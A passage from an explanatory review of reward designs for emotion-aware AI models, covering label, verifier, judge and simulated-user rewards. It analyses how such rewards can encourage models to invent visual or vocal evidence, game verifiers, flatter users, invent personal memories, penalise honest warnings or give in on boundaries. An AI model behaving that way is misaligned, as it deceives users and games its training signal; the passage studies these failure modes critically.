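Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO raised the listeners' ratings by about another 0.3 points. The automatic judge has the same problem as GPT-4o in MultiMood, because the reward model learned from a closely related model. The result is stronger here because the listeners heard the voices, unlike MultiMood's raters, and confirmed the gain without knowing what the model had been rewarded for. For recorded speakers, though, their ratings rose by 0.29 while the judge's rose by 0.45, so roughly a third of the automatic improvement did not appear in the listeners' ratings. The ratings also measure how well a reply fits, so a reply that shares a user's delight in a bad idea may score well.

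With only two replies per prompt, both often received the same score, and when they did, the model learned nothing from them. Performance improved up to eight replies and then levelled off. MultiMood used four, but this may have hurt it less because its averaged reward can take many values, which makes ties rarer than on a five-point scale.

Without the KL penalty, Kimi-Audio's results fell sharply on VoiceBench, a test of general knowledge and instruction-following in spoken conversation. When the penalty was too strong, the model hardly learned to respond to the user's voice. Yang and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.2, which preserved most of the model's general ability while still allowing it to learn.

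## Rewards for staying true to what the model sees and hears

A reply can suit a user's mood and still rest on something that never happened. For example, "I can see you've been crying" would unsettle a sad user whose eyes are dry. A statement is grounded if what the model was shown, told or played supports it, so a reward for grounding has to depend on the recording. Most research on this trains models to watch or listen to a clip, name the emotion and explain the answer, rather than to hold a conversation. It is still useful here because a model that invents evidence when it explains a clip may also do so when it talks to a user.

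### One point for the label, one for the format

Zhao, Wei and Bo (2025), in *R1-Omni*, used about the simplest reward possible. The model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and a single emotion between another, and receives

R = R_label + R_format

R_label is 1 if the emotion matches the dataset's label and 0 otherwise. R_format is 1 if the tags are in place. Neither reward needs a judge model, which saves compute and removes one source of error.

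Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned HumanOmni, a model with half a billion parameters, on 580 clips with written explanations. They then ran GRPO on 15,306 clips from DFEW and MAFW, two collections with emotion labels but no explanations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original HumanOmni directly on the labels. Each cell below gives the share of clips the model got right, followed by its average accuracy across emotions, which counts rare emotions as much as common ones.

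| Test set | Fine-tuned on labels | R1-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| DFEW, mostly film clips | 60.2% / 44.4% | 65.8% / 56.3% |
| MAFW, mostly film clips | 50.4% / 30.4% | 57.7% / 40.0% |
| RAVDESS, actors reading set sentences | 29.3% / 30.8% | 43.0% / 44.7% |

Neither model had trained on RAVDESS, so the gain there suggests that R1-Omni learned something from reinforcement learning that was more general than patterns specific to the two training datasets. However, R1-Omni also had the advantage of the 580 explained clips.

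The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is accurate, though. In one example that Zhao and colleagues discuss, a reply that correctly calls a character angry would earn both points even though it misreads the subtitles it cites as evidence. In another, the model describes a voiceover shifting from a neutral reaction to excitement and anger, which doesn't happen in the clip, and answers "surprise" when the label is "neutral".

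Suppose two replies both correctly answer "sad", but one describes tears that aren't there. Both score 2, so whenever GRPO reinforces the accurate reply, it reinforces the other just as strongly. In mathematics a false step usually spoils the result, so checking the answer also checks some of the working. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EMO-R3* that emotion tasks lack this link between reasoning and answer. With only a handful of labels, a model can easily reach the right one through bad reasoning.

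Rha, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier*, measured how often a model's explanation matches its answer. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only the explanation, asked which emotion it conveyed, and compared this with the tested model's answer. After supervised fine-tuning on a small set of clips with explanations, the two agreed for 70.7% of MAFW clips, and accuracy was 39.0%. Rewarding the label, as in R1-Omni, raised accuracy to 57.7% but lowered agreement to 48.1%.

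### Explanations that agree with the label

Rha and colleagues responded by adding a reward for the explanation. They trained a small text classifier, the Emotional Rationale Verifier, on about 23,000 descriptions. R1-Omni had written most of these, and GPT-4.1 had labelled them with emotions. The verifier reads an explanation sentence by sentence and assigns each sentence up to two emotions. The explanation reward is

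R_E = c / (N − N_neutral)

where c is the number of sentences that convey the correct emotion, N is the number of sentences, and N_neutral is the number that convey no emotion. If the correct label is itself "neutral", the reward is c / N. The total adds one point each for the label and the format, as in R1-Omni.

Suppose the label is "happy" and the explanation has five sentences. Two describe clothes and furniture, two convey happiness and one conveys sadness. The reward is 2 / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. Because the formula excludes neutral sentences, describing the sofa doesn't lower the score. But the model can raise the score to 1 by deleting the sad sentence, even if it was the most accurate observation in the explanation.

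To isolate the effect, Rha and colleagues retrained the model with the same data and settings but without R_E.

| Measure | MAFW, without / with R_E | DFEW, without / with R_E |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation conveys the correct emotion | 32.4% / 48.9% | 41.7% / 59.5% |
| Explanation agrees with the model's answer | 41.0% / 68.6% | 48.7% / 73.1% |
| Answer is correct | 56.8% / 57.5% | 66.2% / 67.3% |

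The explanations became much more consistent while accuracy hardly changed. Including the reward mattered more than its exact design. On MAFW, 46.3% of explanations still conveyed the correct emotion without the neutral-sentence rule, and 47.5% did when the verifier judged whole explanations at once.

Human raters noticed much less improvement. Twenty raters compared how well this model and R1-Omni explained the emotion in the video, using 14 samples from each. This model averaged 3.52 out of 5, and R1-Omni averaged 3.42. The sample is small, but there is also good reason to expect the two kinds of result to differ, because the verifier has no access to the video. It gives "She is smiling broadly" the same credit whether or not she smiles. This reward discourages a model from contradicting itself, but it may also encourage the model to invent evidence for its chosen answer.

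Fang and colleagues let the picture into the check. Their model, which works with still images, first lists what in the scene might cause an emotion, then describes how a person would respond, then draws a conclusion. During training it receives its own first step again with the image and has to say whether the text can describe the picture. A "yes" earns a point. The model also reads its first two steps without the image and names the emotion they convey, which earns a point if it matches the label. The two checks are averaged, and the whole reward is

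R = 0.8 × R_label + 0.1 × R_checks + 0.1 × R_format

so the comparison with the picture controls only a twentieth of the total. Adding the checks raised average accuracy over three test sets from 61.2% to 61.8%. This measures the labels and leaves open whether the descriptions became truer. A model that checks its own work may also approve an object it imagined, for the same reason it imagined it.

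### Grading the reasoning itself

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EmotionThinker*, tried a more ambitious reward for models that listen to speech. They wanted explanations that refer to pitch, energy, pace, intonation and stress, but their starting model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, was bad at recognizing these qualities and identified pitch correctly in only 25.7% of test questions. At that accuracy, a reward for mentioning pitch would mostly have rewarded lucky guesses. Fine-tuning on about 500 hours of speech raised the figure to 75.1%, with similar improvements for the other qualities.

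GPT-4o wrote the examples of good reasoning. For each recording, it received the transcript, the correct emotion and a written list of features, such as pitch and energy, that software had measured or classified. Its instructions were to reason as if it didn't know the answer. The explanations therefore contain real measurements, but GPT-4o wrote them to support an answer it already had.

Wang and colleagues took 20,000 of these explanations as perfect examples, then had GPT-4o write worse versions to order, for instance with factual errors or clumsy sentences. This produced 101,400 scored examples, which they used to train a judge of reasoning. The judge gives 1 to 5 points for each of four qualities: agreement with the facts, the strength of the link between cues and emotion, completeness, and fluency. The reasoning reward is a weighted average,

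R_reason = w₁g₁/5 + w₂g₂/5 + w₃g₃/5 + w₄g₄/5

where each g is a score and the weights add up to 1. It enters the full reward as

R = 0.3 × R_format + 1.0 × R_label + 0.5 × τ × R_reason

The factor τ is a "trustworthiness weight". For each prompt, Wang and colleagues average the reasoning reward over the replies with the right label and, separately, over those with the wrong one. If the right answers have reasoning at least as good, τ is 1. Otherwise

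τ = exp(average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

If the average is 0.6 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones, τ is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the judge's scores keep most of their influence even though they were higher for the reasoning behind the wrong answers. Since R_reason always lies between 0.2 and 1, τ can't fall below e^(−0.8), about 0.45. It can therefore reduce the reasoning reward but not remove it, although Wang and colleagues call it a gate. The same τ applies to every reply in the group, so it can't single out a correct answer with an invented explanation.

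The ordinary weights give stronger protection. A wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns at most 0.8, while a correct answer in the right format earns at least 1.3 before its reasoning is scored. Good reasoning can lift a reply above others with the same label result, but it can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one in the right format.

Wang and colleagues began training with only the label and format rewards. They added the reasoning reward only after accuracy had settled above a threshold, such as 50%, to keep a noisy, open-ended score from dominating before the model had learned the basic task. They tested each part of the design by removing it.

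| Training | Emotion accuracy | Reasoning score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after speech training | 52.6% | 3.41 |
| SFT on the same data | 53.9% | 3.78 |
| GRPO, label and format only | 62.9% | 3.45 |
| Full reward, untrained judge | 66.7% | 3.36 |
| Full reward, without τ | 67.7% | 3.74 |
| Full reward, without the delayed start | 62.8% | 3.76 |
| Full reward | 68.9% | 3.98 |

The label reward raised accuracy by ten points and barely changed the reasoning score, much as one would expect from R1-Omni's reward. Delaying the reasoning reward made the largest difference to accuracy. Without the delay, the model was no more accurate than with the label reward alone. Raising the reasoning weight from 0.5 to 1.0 also lowered accuracy, to 65.5%.

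GPT-4o gave the reasoning scores in the table, using the same four criteria that the judge had learned from GPT-4o's examples. A better test comes from four human reviewers, who rated 20 explanations from each of five models. EmotionThinker averaged 4.4, against 3.5 for the original Qwen2.5-Omni. It scored highly for completeness, at 4.7. Agreement with the facts was still its weakest quality, at 3.7, though the original model scored only 2.4. But the reviewers did not rate the version trained with labels alone, so their scores don't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning reward and how much from the 500 hours of speech training.

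### Attention to people and to the order of events

Video offers a model many shortcuts. A birthday cake suggests happiness even if the person behind it looks miserable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectOmni*, therefore rewarded reasoning that concentrates on people and follows events in time:

R = R_format + R_label + 0.2 × R_people + 0.2 × R_order

A judge model sets R_people by checking the model's written account for facial expressions, body movements and interactions. It sets R_order by checking for words such as "initially", "then" and "finally", and for a believable emotional progression. The judge receives only that text, so "Initially she frowns, then her shoulders relax" can earn both rewards even if the woman sits still throughout.

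Wang and colleagues also changed how the judge scores. When it graded replies one at a time, more than 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale, which left GRPO little difference to learn from. They then showed the judge all four replies to a prompt together and asked it to rank them as well as score them. The typical spread within a group (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from 0.049 to 0.138. The wider spread helps if it reflects real differences in quality, but when the four explanations are equally good, a forced ranking creates artificial differences that GRPO then trains on.

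On IntentBench, a test of 2,689 questions about emotions and intentions in video, the average score rose from 69.2% to 71.9%. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on emotion questions (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3) and by 3.6 points on "how" questions (1.3 to 5.9). These gains are modest but look real, since both intervals exclude zero.

The paper's most striking result, a gain of 14.3 points on "when" questions, is weak evidence. The published category sizes and percentages imply that there were only 14 such questions, so the model answered two more of them correctly. The overall average gives all eight categories equal weight, so those two answers account for about 1.8 of its 2.7-point rise. If every question counted equally, the rise would be about 1.4 points. On another test, Daily-Omni, the model did slightly better with either new reward alone (62.6% with the people reward, 62.4% with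 the order reward) than with both (61.9%).

Accuracy on questions about deception fell by 4 points, though the interval, from −9 to +1, is compatible with no change. Wang and colleagues suggest that relying more on visible emotion may make a model less sensitive to mismatches between behaviour and intention. Such a model might misread someone who smiles while saying "I'm fine".

AffectOmni compares its reasoning with the video only after training. A second model condenses the reasoning into instructions for SAM3, a system that outlines requested objects or people in video frames. In a test with 100 questions, annotators saw the question and the outlines but not the reasoning or the answer. When they judged the outlined subject relevant, AffectOmni's answer was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% when they judged it irrelevant. This could help someone decide which answers to double-check.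 But outlining "the man in the checkered shirt" confirms only that he is in the video, and gives little evidence of whether he looked relieved.

### Objects and sounds that aren't there

Claims about objects are easier to check than claims about emotions. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that contradict a picture, such as "What color is the ball?" when the photograph shows a surfing dog and no ball. A language model rewrote ordinary questions to mention an absent object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relationship, and wrote suitable answers. Human annotators reviewed the results. The dataset has 20,000 examples, 2,000 of them reserved for testing.

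The reward is +1 if the model's answer means the same as the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. A text-only language model compares the two answers. Unlike the judges of emotional reasoning, it doesn't need the image, because people have already checked the reference answer against the image. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the models, which are all now old, had accepted something false about the image.

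| Model | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning had the best result in every row, but it was less stable. Results for Qwen2-VL-7B varied by about 5 points between runs, compared with less than 1 point after SFT. InstructBLIP collapsed during training and began producing long, repetitive and irrelevant text. Its hallucination rate still fell, perhaps because irrelevant text contains fewer false claims about the picture. Its overall quality score also fell, from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4.

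Every question in this collection contains a false assumption, so a model could also do well by denying whatever it is asked about. Zhang and colleagues used nine general tests of vision and language to check whether performance had dropped elsewhere. Qwen2-VL-7B's performance changed little on most of them, so it is unlikely to be denying things indiscriminately. InstructBLIP's performance fell by about three quarters on two of the tests.

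Sound creates a different conflict, because a model may report hearing an instrument that it can only see. In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues muted one instrument at a time in 39 videos of people playing music together. They then asked models whether the muted instrument's sound was present, with a warning that some sound was missing. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered correctly 9.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.5%. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100% without using the audio.

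Their training method, RL-CoMM, brings in a second model that receives the audio without the video. Given the question and the correct answer, this model writes an account of what the recording contains. The model in training writes separate accounts of the sound and the picture before answering. It earns an audio reward according to

R_audio = 1 if similarity > 0.8 and the answer is correct, otherwise 0

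where the similarity is between the two accounts of the sound, as measured by a text-embedding model. The audio-only model can still make mistakes, but it can't infer a cello from the sight of one.

A further reward measures how well the model's descriptions of sound and picture fit together, and adds a point if the answer is correct. This helps with ordinary videos. But when a video shows a cello and the sound is muted, an accurate reply has to say that the cello is visible and its sound is missing, and a reward for coherence may push the model to make the two descriptions agree. In a second stage, Ye and colleagues train the model on the correct answers and push it toward more confident predictions.

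| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Muted instruments | Questions about music videos | Sounds imagined from pictures | Objects imagined from sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.2% | 55.0% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| After SFT | 5.5% | 70.4% | – | – |
| After ordinary GRPO | 15.1% | 70.1% | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| After RL-CoMM | 27.4% | 79.5% | 65.6% | 79.0% |

All the figures are accuracies. The last two columns come from AVHBench, which tests whether what a model hears misleads it about what it sees, or the reverse. SFT made the model much better at answering questions about music videos but slightly worse at noticing when an instrument was muted, so accuracy on ordinary questions can rise while the model still favors what it sees over what it hears. RL-CoMM raised accuracy on every test, but the trained model still reported hearing nearly three quarters of the muted instruments. On the music questions,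 the new rewards brought accuracy to 74.5%, and the confidence stage added another 5 points.

*Learning What to Attend First* (2025) applies a related idea to emotion. It gives the model a point if its reasoning starts with the sound or the visuals, whichever conveys the emotion in a clip, and a classifier finds the correct emotion in that part of the text. For the user who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, with a calm face, the reasoning would have to begin with the voice. This makes the model less likely to judge the emotion from the face before considering the sound. However, the classifier reads only a description of the voice, so it can't verify that it is accurate.

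### What an emotion label can establish

An emotion label is less objective than the fact that a muted cello makes no sound, and its meaning depends on how the dataset's makers obtained it.

EmotionThinker's sources include IEMOCAP, in which actors perform scripts and improvisations, MEAD, in which 60 actors express eight emotions on request, and the *Friends* scenes in MELD. R1-Omni was trained mainly on film clips. When actors follow instructions, the label may be the emotion they were asked to portray, while the labels for *Friends* scenes record what annotators thought the character was expressing. Neither kind of label establishes what the performer felt. EMO-R3 uses pictures such as landscapes labelled "awe", where the label refers to the viewer's emotion.

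R1-Omni's prompt is sensibly limited to the emotion conveyed by the characters that is "the most obvious to you", so a label based on observers' judgments is a reasonable answer. The problem arises when a developer uses a model trained on such labels to tell people how they feel.

Psychologists disagree about how much an expression reveals. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many other ways, and the same expression can accompany different emotions. The researchers concluded that a face alone is not a reliable guide to a feeling, and that culture and situation make a large difference.

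Other researchers, in a tradition associated with Paul Ekman, argue that some facial expressions have widely shared meanings. Alan Cowen and colleagues supported this view in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), which analysed six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations across the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't establish what people feel, since someone can smile at a wedding without being happy.

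Both positions allow that a model could learn something useful from faces and voices. They differ over how confidently it could infer a feeling from an expression, and Barrett's criticism applies most strongly to a reward that accepts exactly one answer. In one recording used to demonstrate EmotionThinker, a woman says, "I just stood in this line for an hour." The label is "sad", so the original Qwen2.5-Omni's answer of "angry" would earn nothing, although many people would be annoyed after an hour in a queue. In its reasoning, EmotionThinker concluded that she was "sad or frustrated".

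Written descriptions allow for more shades of meaning than a single label, so a near miss can earn partial credit. In *MECap-R1*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe emotional speech and rewarded descriptions that resembled a reference description. They average the vectors of words associated with each emotion to get one vector per emotion, then measure how similar a description is to each of these vectors. The emotion reward is the cosine similarity between the resulting sets of scores for the model's description and the reference. Removing this reward while keeping the rewards for similar wording lowered GPT-4's average rating of emotional overlap only slightly, from 5.84 to 5.43. The reference descriptions also still reflect how annotators heard 19 professional actors.

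A conversational model can describe what it notices and ask about the user's feelings instead of stating its guess as fact. For example, it could say, "Your voice sounds a little shaky. Is something wrong?" None of the emotion rewards described here would give the model credit for asking.

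## Rewards taken from the user's emotional reaction

A reward computed from a single reply can't take into account what happens next, which partly determines whether a question like "Is something wrong?" was a good one. Several research teams therefore let the conversation continue and reward the model for how the user feels afterwards. Most of these teams use a simulated user, which is a language model that plays a person and reports that person's mood, because real users are slow and expensive and a half-trained model could hurt them.

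The trained models in this section all converse in text. A simulated user can hide a feeling behind calm words, and there is no shaking voice to reveal it. One project uses people's faces and voices, but only to compute the reward.

### How RLVER turns a mood into a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small text-only model on the moods of simulated users. They took the simulator from SAGE, a test of social skill in language models that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, had introduced earlier that year. A training conversation runs like this:

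1. A language model invents a person from a few character traits and three sample remarks, filling in a name, job, hobbies and way of speaking.
2. It writes the background to the conversation: what happened, who is in conflict and what the person has already tried. It also gives the person a hidden intention and spells out which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood.
3. The model in training replies to the person's opening message.
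4. The simulator works out what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the person would feel about it. It then changes a mood score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
5. The simulator writes the person's next message to match the new mood, and the model replies again.

The conversation ends when the mood reaches 100 and the person says goodbye, when it falls to zero, or after ten turns (the list of training settings gives eight). The reward for the whole conversation is

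r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the last mood score. A person who finishes at 58 earns the model 0.58. The simulator's instructions define the score as a mixture of mood and engagement, so it measures how much the person is enjoying the conversation. That can differ from how much good the conversation is doing.

Wang and colleagues generated 500 training scenarios and divided them almost evenly among eight hidden intentions. In 66, the person wants the model to agree that they are not at fault, so an honest reply should lower the model's score if they were partly to blame. In another 57, the person wants sincere praise for what they did. But in 132 others, the person wants a critical analysis of the problem or help with self-reflection, and flattery should score poorly. This variety makes it harder for the model to succeed with one style.

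The table shows average final moods on 100 new scenarios and in casual conversation, followed by the share of conversations that ended with a mood below 10.

| Model | Emotional support | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.3 / 76% | 37.8 / 58% |
| PPO | 61.7 / 23% | 53.4 / 37% |
| PPO, reasoning before each reply | 79.2 / 9% | 62.1 / 30% |
| GRPO | 68.3 / 10% | 49.2 / 40% |
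| GRPO, reasoning before each reply | 72.0 / 10% | 53.0 / 42% |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 / 14% | 83.0 / 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 / 4% | 83.3 / 11% |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, on emotional support. It lost little elsewhere, with accuracy on a mathematics test falling from 77.8% to 76.6%. It did worse in casual conversation, where the simulated person may want to talk about an interest or may wait for the model to lead, and 30% of its conversations still failed. It beat o3 by 16 points at emotional support but trailed it by 21 points in casual conversation, so much of what it learned seems specific to comforting people.

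Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, classify the strategies in the replies. Praise and "deep empathy" became more common during training, while advice stayed rare. Deep empathy includes telling a story from the supporter's own life. In one example, the supporter recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A language model that offers such a memory has made it up. Wang and colleagues report deep empathy as a single category, so it is unclear how often the trained model invented memories.

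Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding simulated user, which never reveals its hidden intention and cheers up only when a reply addresses it. This user responded well to 33.1% of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. The best version scored 66.4 when trained with the demanding user, down from 79.2 with the standard one. Training with the demanding user also lowered its score on demanding users, from 59.6 to 44.7. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. The standard user was better for training, but it also responds to general encouragement, which is awkward if the aim is to help people who need more than that.

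### What makes the score "verifiable"

In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known solution. Wang and colleagues use the term for a mood score that the simulator derives from the persona, background and conversation by a stated procedure. A developer can read the simulator's reasoning and see why the mood fell. But nobody can check the score against a real person's feelings, because the user is simulated, so the score may be consistent and still wrong.

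Wang and colleagues present the procedure as a way to avoid the reward hacking seen with learned reward models. However, the scores come from DeepSeek-V3, which is itself a neural network with learned tendencies. DeepSeek-V3 is also the default simulated user in both training and testing, so although the test scenarios are new, the model is scored by the same system it was trained to score well with.

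The prompts for the policy and the simulated user also favour responses that please the user. The policy is told "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer", and the simulated user's goals include "to satisfy your emotional value through talking". A policy that followed its prompt perfectly might never tell a friend anything unwelcome.

The evidence for the mood score's validity comes from SAGE, in which Zhang and colleagues compared the score with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire for assessing relationships such as that between a counsellor and a client. It covers empathy, regard, sincerity and whether the regard is unconditional. The mood scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the inventory and at 0.79 with measures of empathy in individual replies.

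These figures are high, but no client filled in the inventory. DeepSeek-V3 rated 12 of its statements based on the simulated user's private thoughts, which DeepSeek-V3 had written in the same step as the mood score. The correlation of 0.82 is good evidence that the simulator is consistent, writing unhappy thoughts when it lowers the mood, but poor evidence that a person would have felt the same. Even the sincerity ratings can show only that the simulated user found the model sincere.

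The simulator also both plays the user and scores the model, roles that a stronger test would separate. If it wrongly predicts how a grieving person would take a remark, both its reply and its score will be wrong, with no separate evaluator to expose the mistake.

Using human judges instead would not solve every problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in their companion-model project *Echo-N1*, argue that there is no universal standard for an empathetic reply. An expressive person may enjoy a remark that an avoidant person finds intrusive, and outside annotators tend to judge by their own preferences. The team therefore had a language model infer what each user would want, then asked the conversation's original annotator to verify the result, a human check that RLVER's score lacks.

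*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about simulated users in general. This text-only benchmark covers comforting someone, holding a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, and getting to know a stranger. The researchers tested 15 models with two different simulators. Qwen3-Max came third when it also played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. Each model evidently ranks higher when it also plays the user, but without those cases the two rankings agree closely (rank correlation 0.93).

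Zhu and colleagues then asked people to converse with two anonymous models in the same scenario and choose the one that handled it better. More than 4,000 of these judgments produced a ranking that correlated at 0.82 with the Qwen3-Max simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with both simulators but fourth with people. People preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because it tended to use phrases like "let's figure this out together".

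A simulated user is therefore reasonable for a rough comparison of existing models. Training demands more of the simulator, because training reinforces any reply that raises the score, including replies that the simulator overvalues. The people in the study were also acting out someone else's troubles, so their choices may differ from those of a person in real distress.

### Which reply earned the reward

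A final mood score doesn't show which replies produced it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. RLVER's main solution is to apply the final score to the whole conversation, so GRPO reinforces every reply in a successful conversation equally, including any bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues divide the credit more finely. Their simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100: the strength of the user's negative emotion, and the relationship, meaning the user's willingness to trust and engage with the model. Each scenario has its own starting, success and failure values for both. The outcome reward on each scale is 0 at the starting value, +1 at the success value and −1 at the failure value, with proportional scores in between, and the two scales count equally. For each reply they also calculate

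turn reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

They then combine this with A, the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole conversation:

credit for a reply = A + 15 × (turn reward − average turn reward in the conversation)

The differences from the average add up to zero, so this step shifts credit between replies without changing the total for the conversation.

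*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead compares alternative replies at the same point in a conversation. Its text-only assistant helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a place. The assistant writes several possible replies, and a simulator predicts the user's next emotion after each one, which is scored +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The "emotion advantage" is GRPO's advantage computed from these scores. This avoids penalising the assistant for a bad-tempered user, because all the replies face the same user. One of the replies, chosen at random, then continues the conversation.

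An invented conversation shows how the methods differ. A lonely man says he is about to send most of his savings to a woman he met online three weeks ago. The model listens, then warns him that many frauds work this way, which hurts him. It helps him plan a video call to check who she is, he decides to keep the money for now, and the model acknowledges how hard that was. His mood (100 minus his negative emotion) and the relationship both start at 40, and success means reaching 65 on both. The last column assumes that the conversation went well enough, compared with others from the same start, to have an advantage A of 1.

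| Reply | Mood after | Relationship after | Turn reward | Adjustment | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Listens | 44 | 44 | 0.04 | +0.225 | 1.225 |
| 2. Warns him | 38 | 40 | −0.05 | −1.125 | −0.125 |
| 3. Helps him check | 43 | 45 | 0.05 | +0.375 | 1.375 |
| 4. Supports his decision | 50 | 50 | 0.06 | +0.525 | 1.525 |

RLVER would score this conversation 0.50, based on the final mood. EIBench's outcome reward would be 0.40, because both scales have moved 10 of the 25 points needed for success. If only the outcome counted, the warning would get the same advantage of 1 as the other three replies. EIBench's turn rewards lower its advantage to −0.125, so training makes the warning slightly less likely even though it led to the good ending.

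The emotion advantage penalizes the warning even more. Suppose the four alternatives for the second reply are the warning (−1), delighted encouragement (+1), and two neutral questions about the woman (0 each). The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the warning gets −1.41 and the encouragement gets +1.41. The calculation does not include his later recovery.

Scoring only the final mood therefore penalizes honest warnings less, but it can still penalize them. If the model had encouraged him throughout and he had finished at 66, RLVER would have given that conversation a higher reward. The reward depends only on the conversation, so the loss of his savings a week later doesn't lower it. An honest conversation that ended just after the warning would score only 0.38.

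Turn rewards make learning much more effective, as measured by the simulator itself. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, and its average score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to +100. It reached only −4.9 without the turn rewards, and +10.0 when they added the rewards without subtracting the average. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, simulated the user, the full method raised the score from −23.7 to +16.6, so most of the improvement carried over to another simulator.

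The gain on SAGE was smaller, from 16.3 to 28.7. RLVER raised a model of similar size by 66 points on SAGE's test after training it with SAGE's own simulator. The projects used different models, scenarios and training methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if part of RLVER's improvement came from learning what one simulator scores highly.

Holding a boundary was the hardest task in EIBench. All 15 existing models left the user in a worse state than at the start, and training raised Qwen3-8B's score only from −21.4 to +0.2. Zhu and colleagues set realistic targets for these scenarios, so a model can succeed while the user remains somewhat frustrated. But the reward formula includes only the user's emotion and the relationship, not whether the model kept the boundary, so giving in could score well unless the simulator's instructions prevent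 it.

Feng and colleagues' task is useful here because software can check whether the assistant met the user's request. They trained versions of the assistant with the emotion advantage, a reward for completing the task, or both. Sentiment is the simulated user's average emotion per turn, from −1 to +1, and errors are details the assistant left out or invented.

| Training | Tasks completed | Sentiment | Errors |
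|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| SFT with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Then emotion advantage only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Then task reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Then both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training with the emotion advantage alone produced the happiest simulated users but the fewest completed tasks. Adding the task reward reversed the loss in task completion but removed most of the extra happiness. The effect depends on the model, since Phi-3.5-mini completed slightly more tasks after training on emotion alone (49.8%, up from 47.5%), although it also made more errors.

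Feng and colleagues also recruited real people to try the assistant. The 99 who used the version with both rewards rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the 98 who used the version without emotion training, a small difference for samples of this size. None of the participants used the version trained on emotion alone, so it is unknown whether real users would have been as happy with a failed booking as the simulated users were.

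### One rating for a whole conversation

Real people can supply the reward, for instance by clicking thumbs-up. A rating given at the end of a conversation covers more of the experience, but it makes credit assignment very hard. In CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between people, calls average 159 turns, and participants did not rate how positive or negative they had felt until the call was over.

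*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) presents LLM-GELI, a method that uses a language model, o3-mini, to divide one participant's rating among the other speaker's remarks. Given the transcript and the rating, o3-mini assigns each remark a positive, negative or zero share, and the shares must add up to the rating.

In the multimodal version, o3-mini also receives a text description of how the listener reacted. To produce it, software measures the pitch, loudness and steadiness of the listener's voice, detects gaze, nods and smiles, estimates the strength of eight facial expressions, and averages the results over each remark. In one call, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. From the transcript alone, this looks like friendly interest, and the text-only version gave it a neutral or slightly positive share. The multimodal version gave it a clearly negative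 share, probably because the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable.

The shares then serve as training labels for a small text-only reward model, which scores replies while PPO trains Llama-2, an old model that is also text-only. The faces and voices affect Llama-2 only through these labels. Llama-2 may learn that people dislike some questions, but it can't detect a flinch from the person it is talking to.

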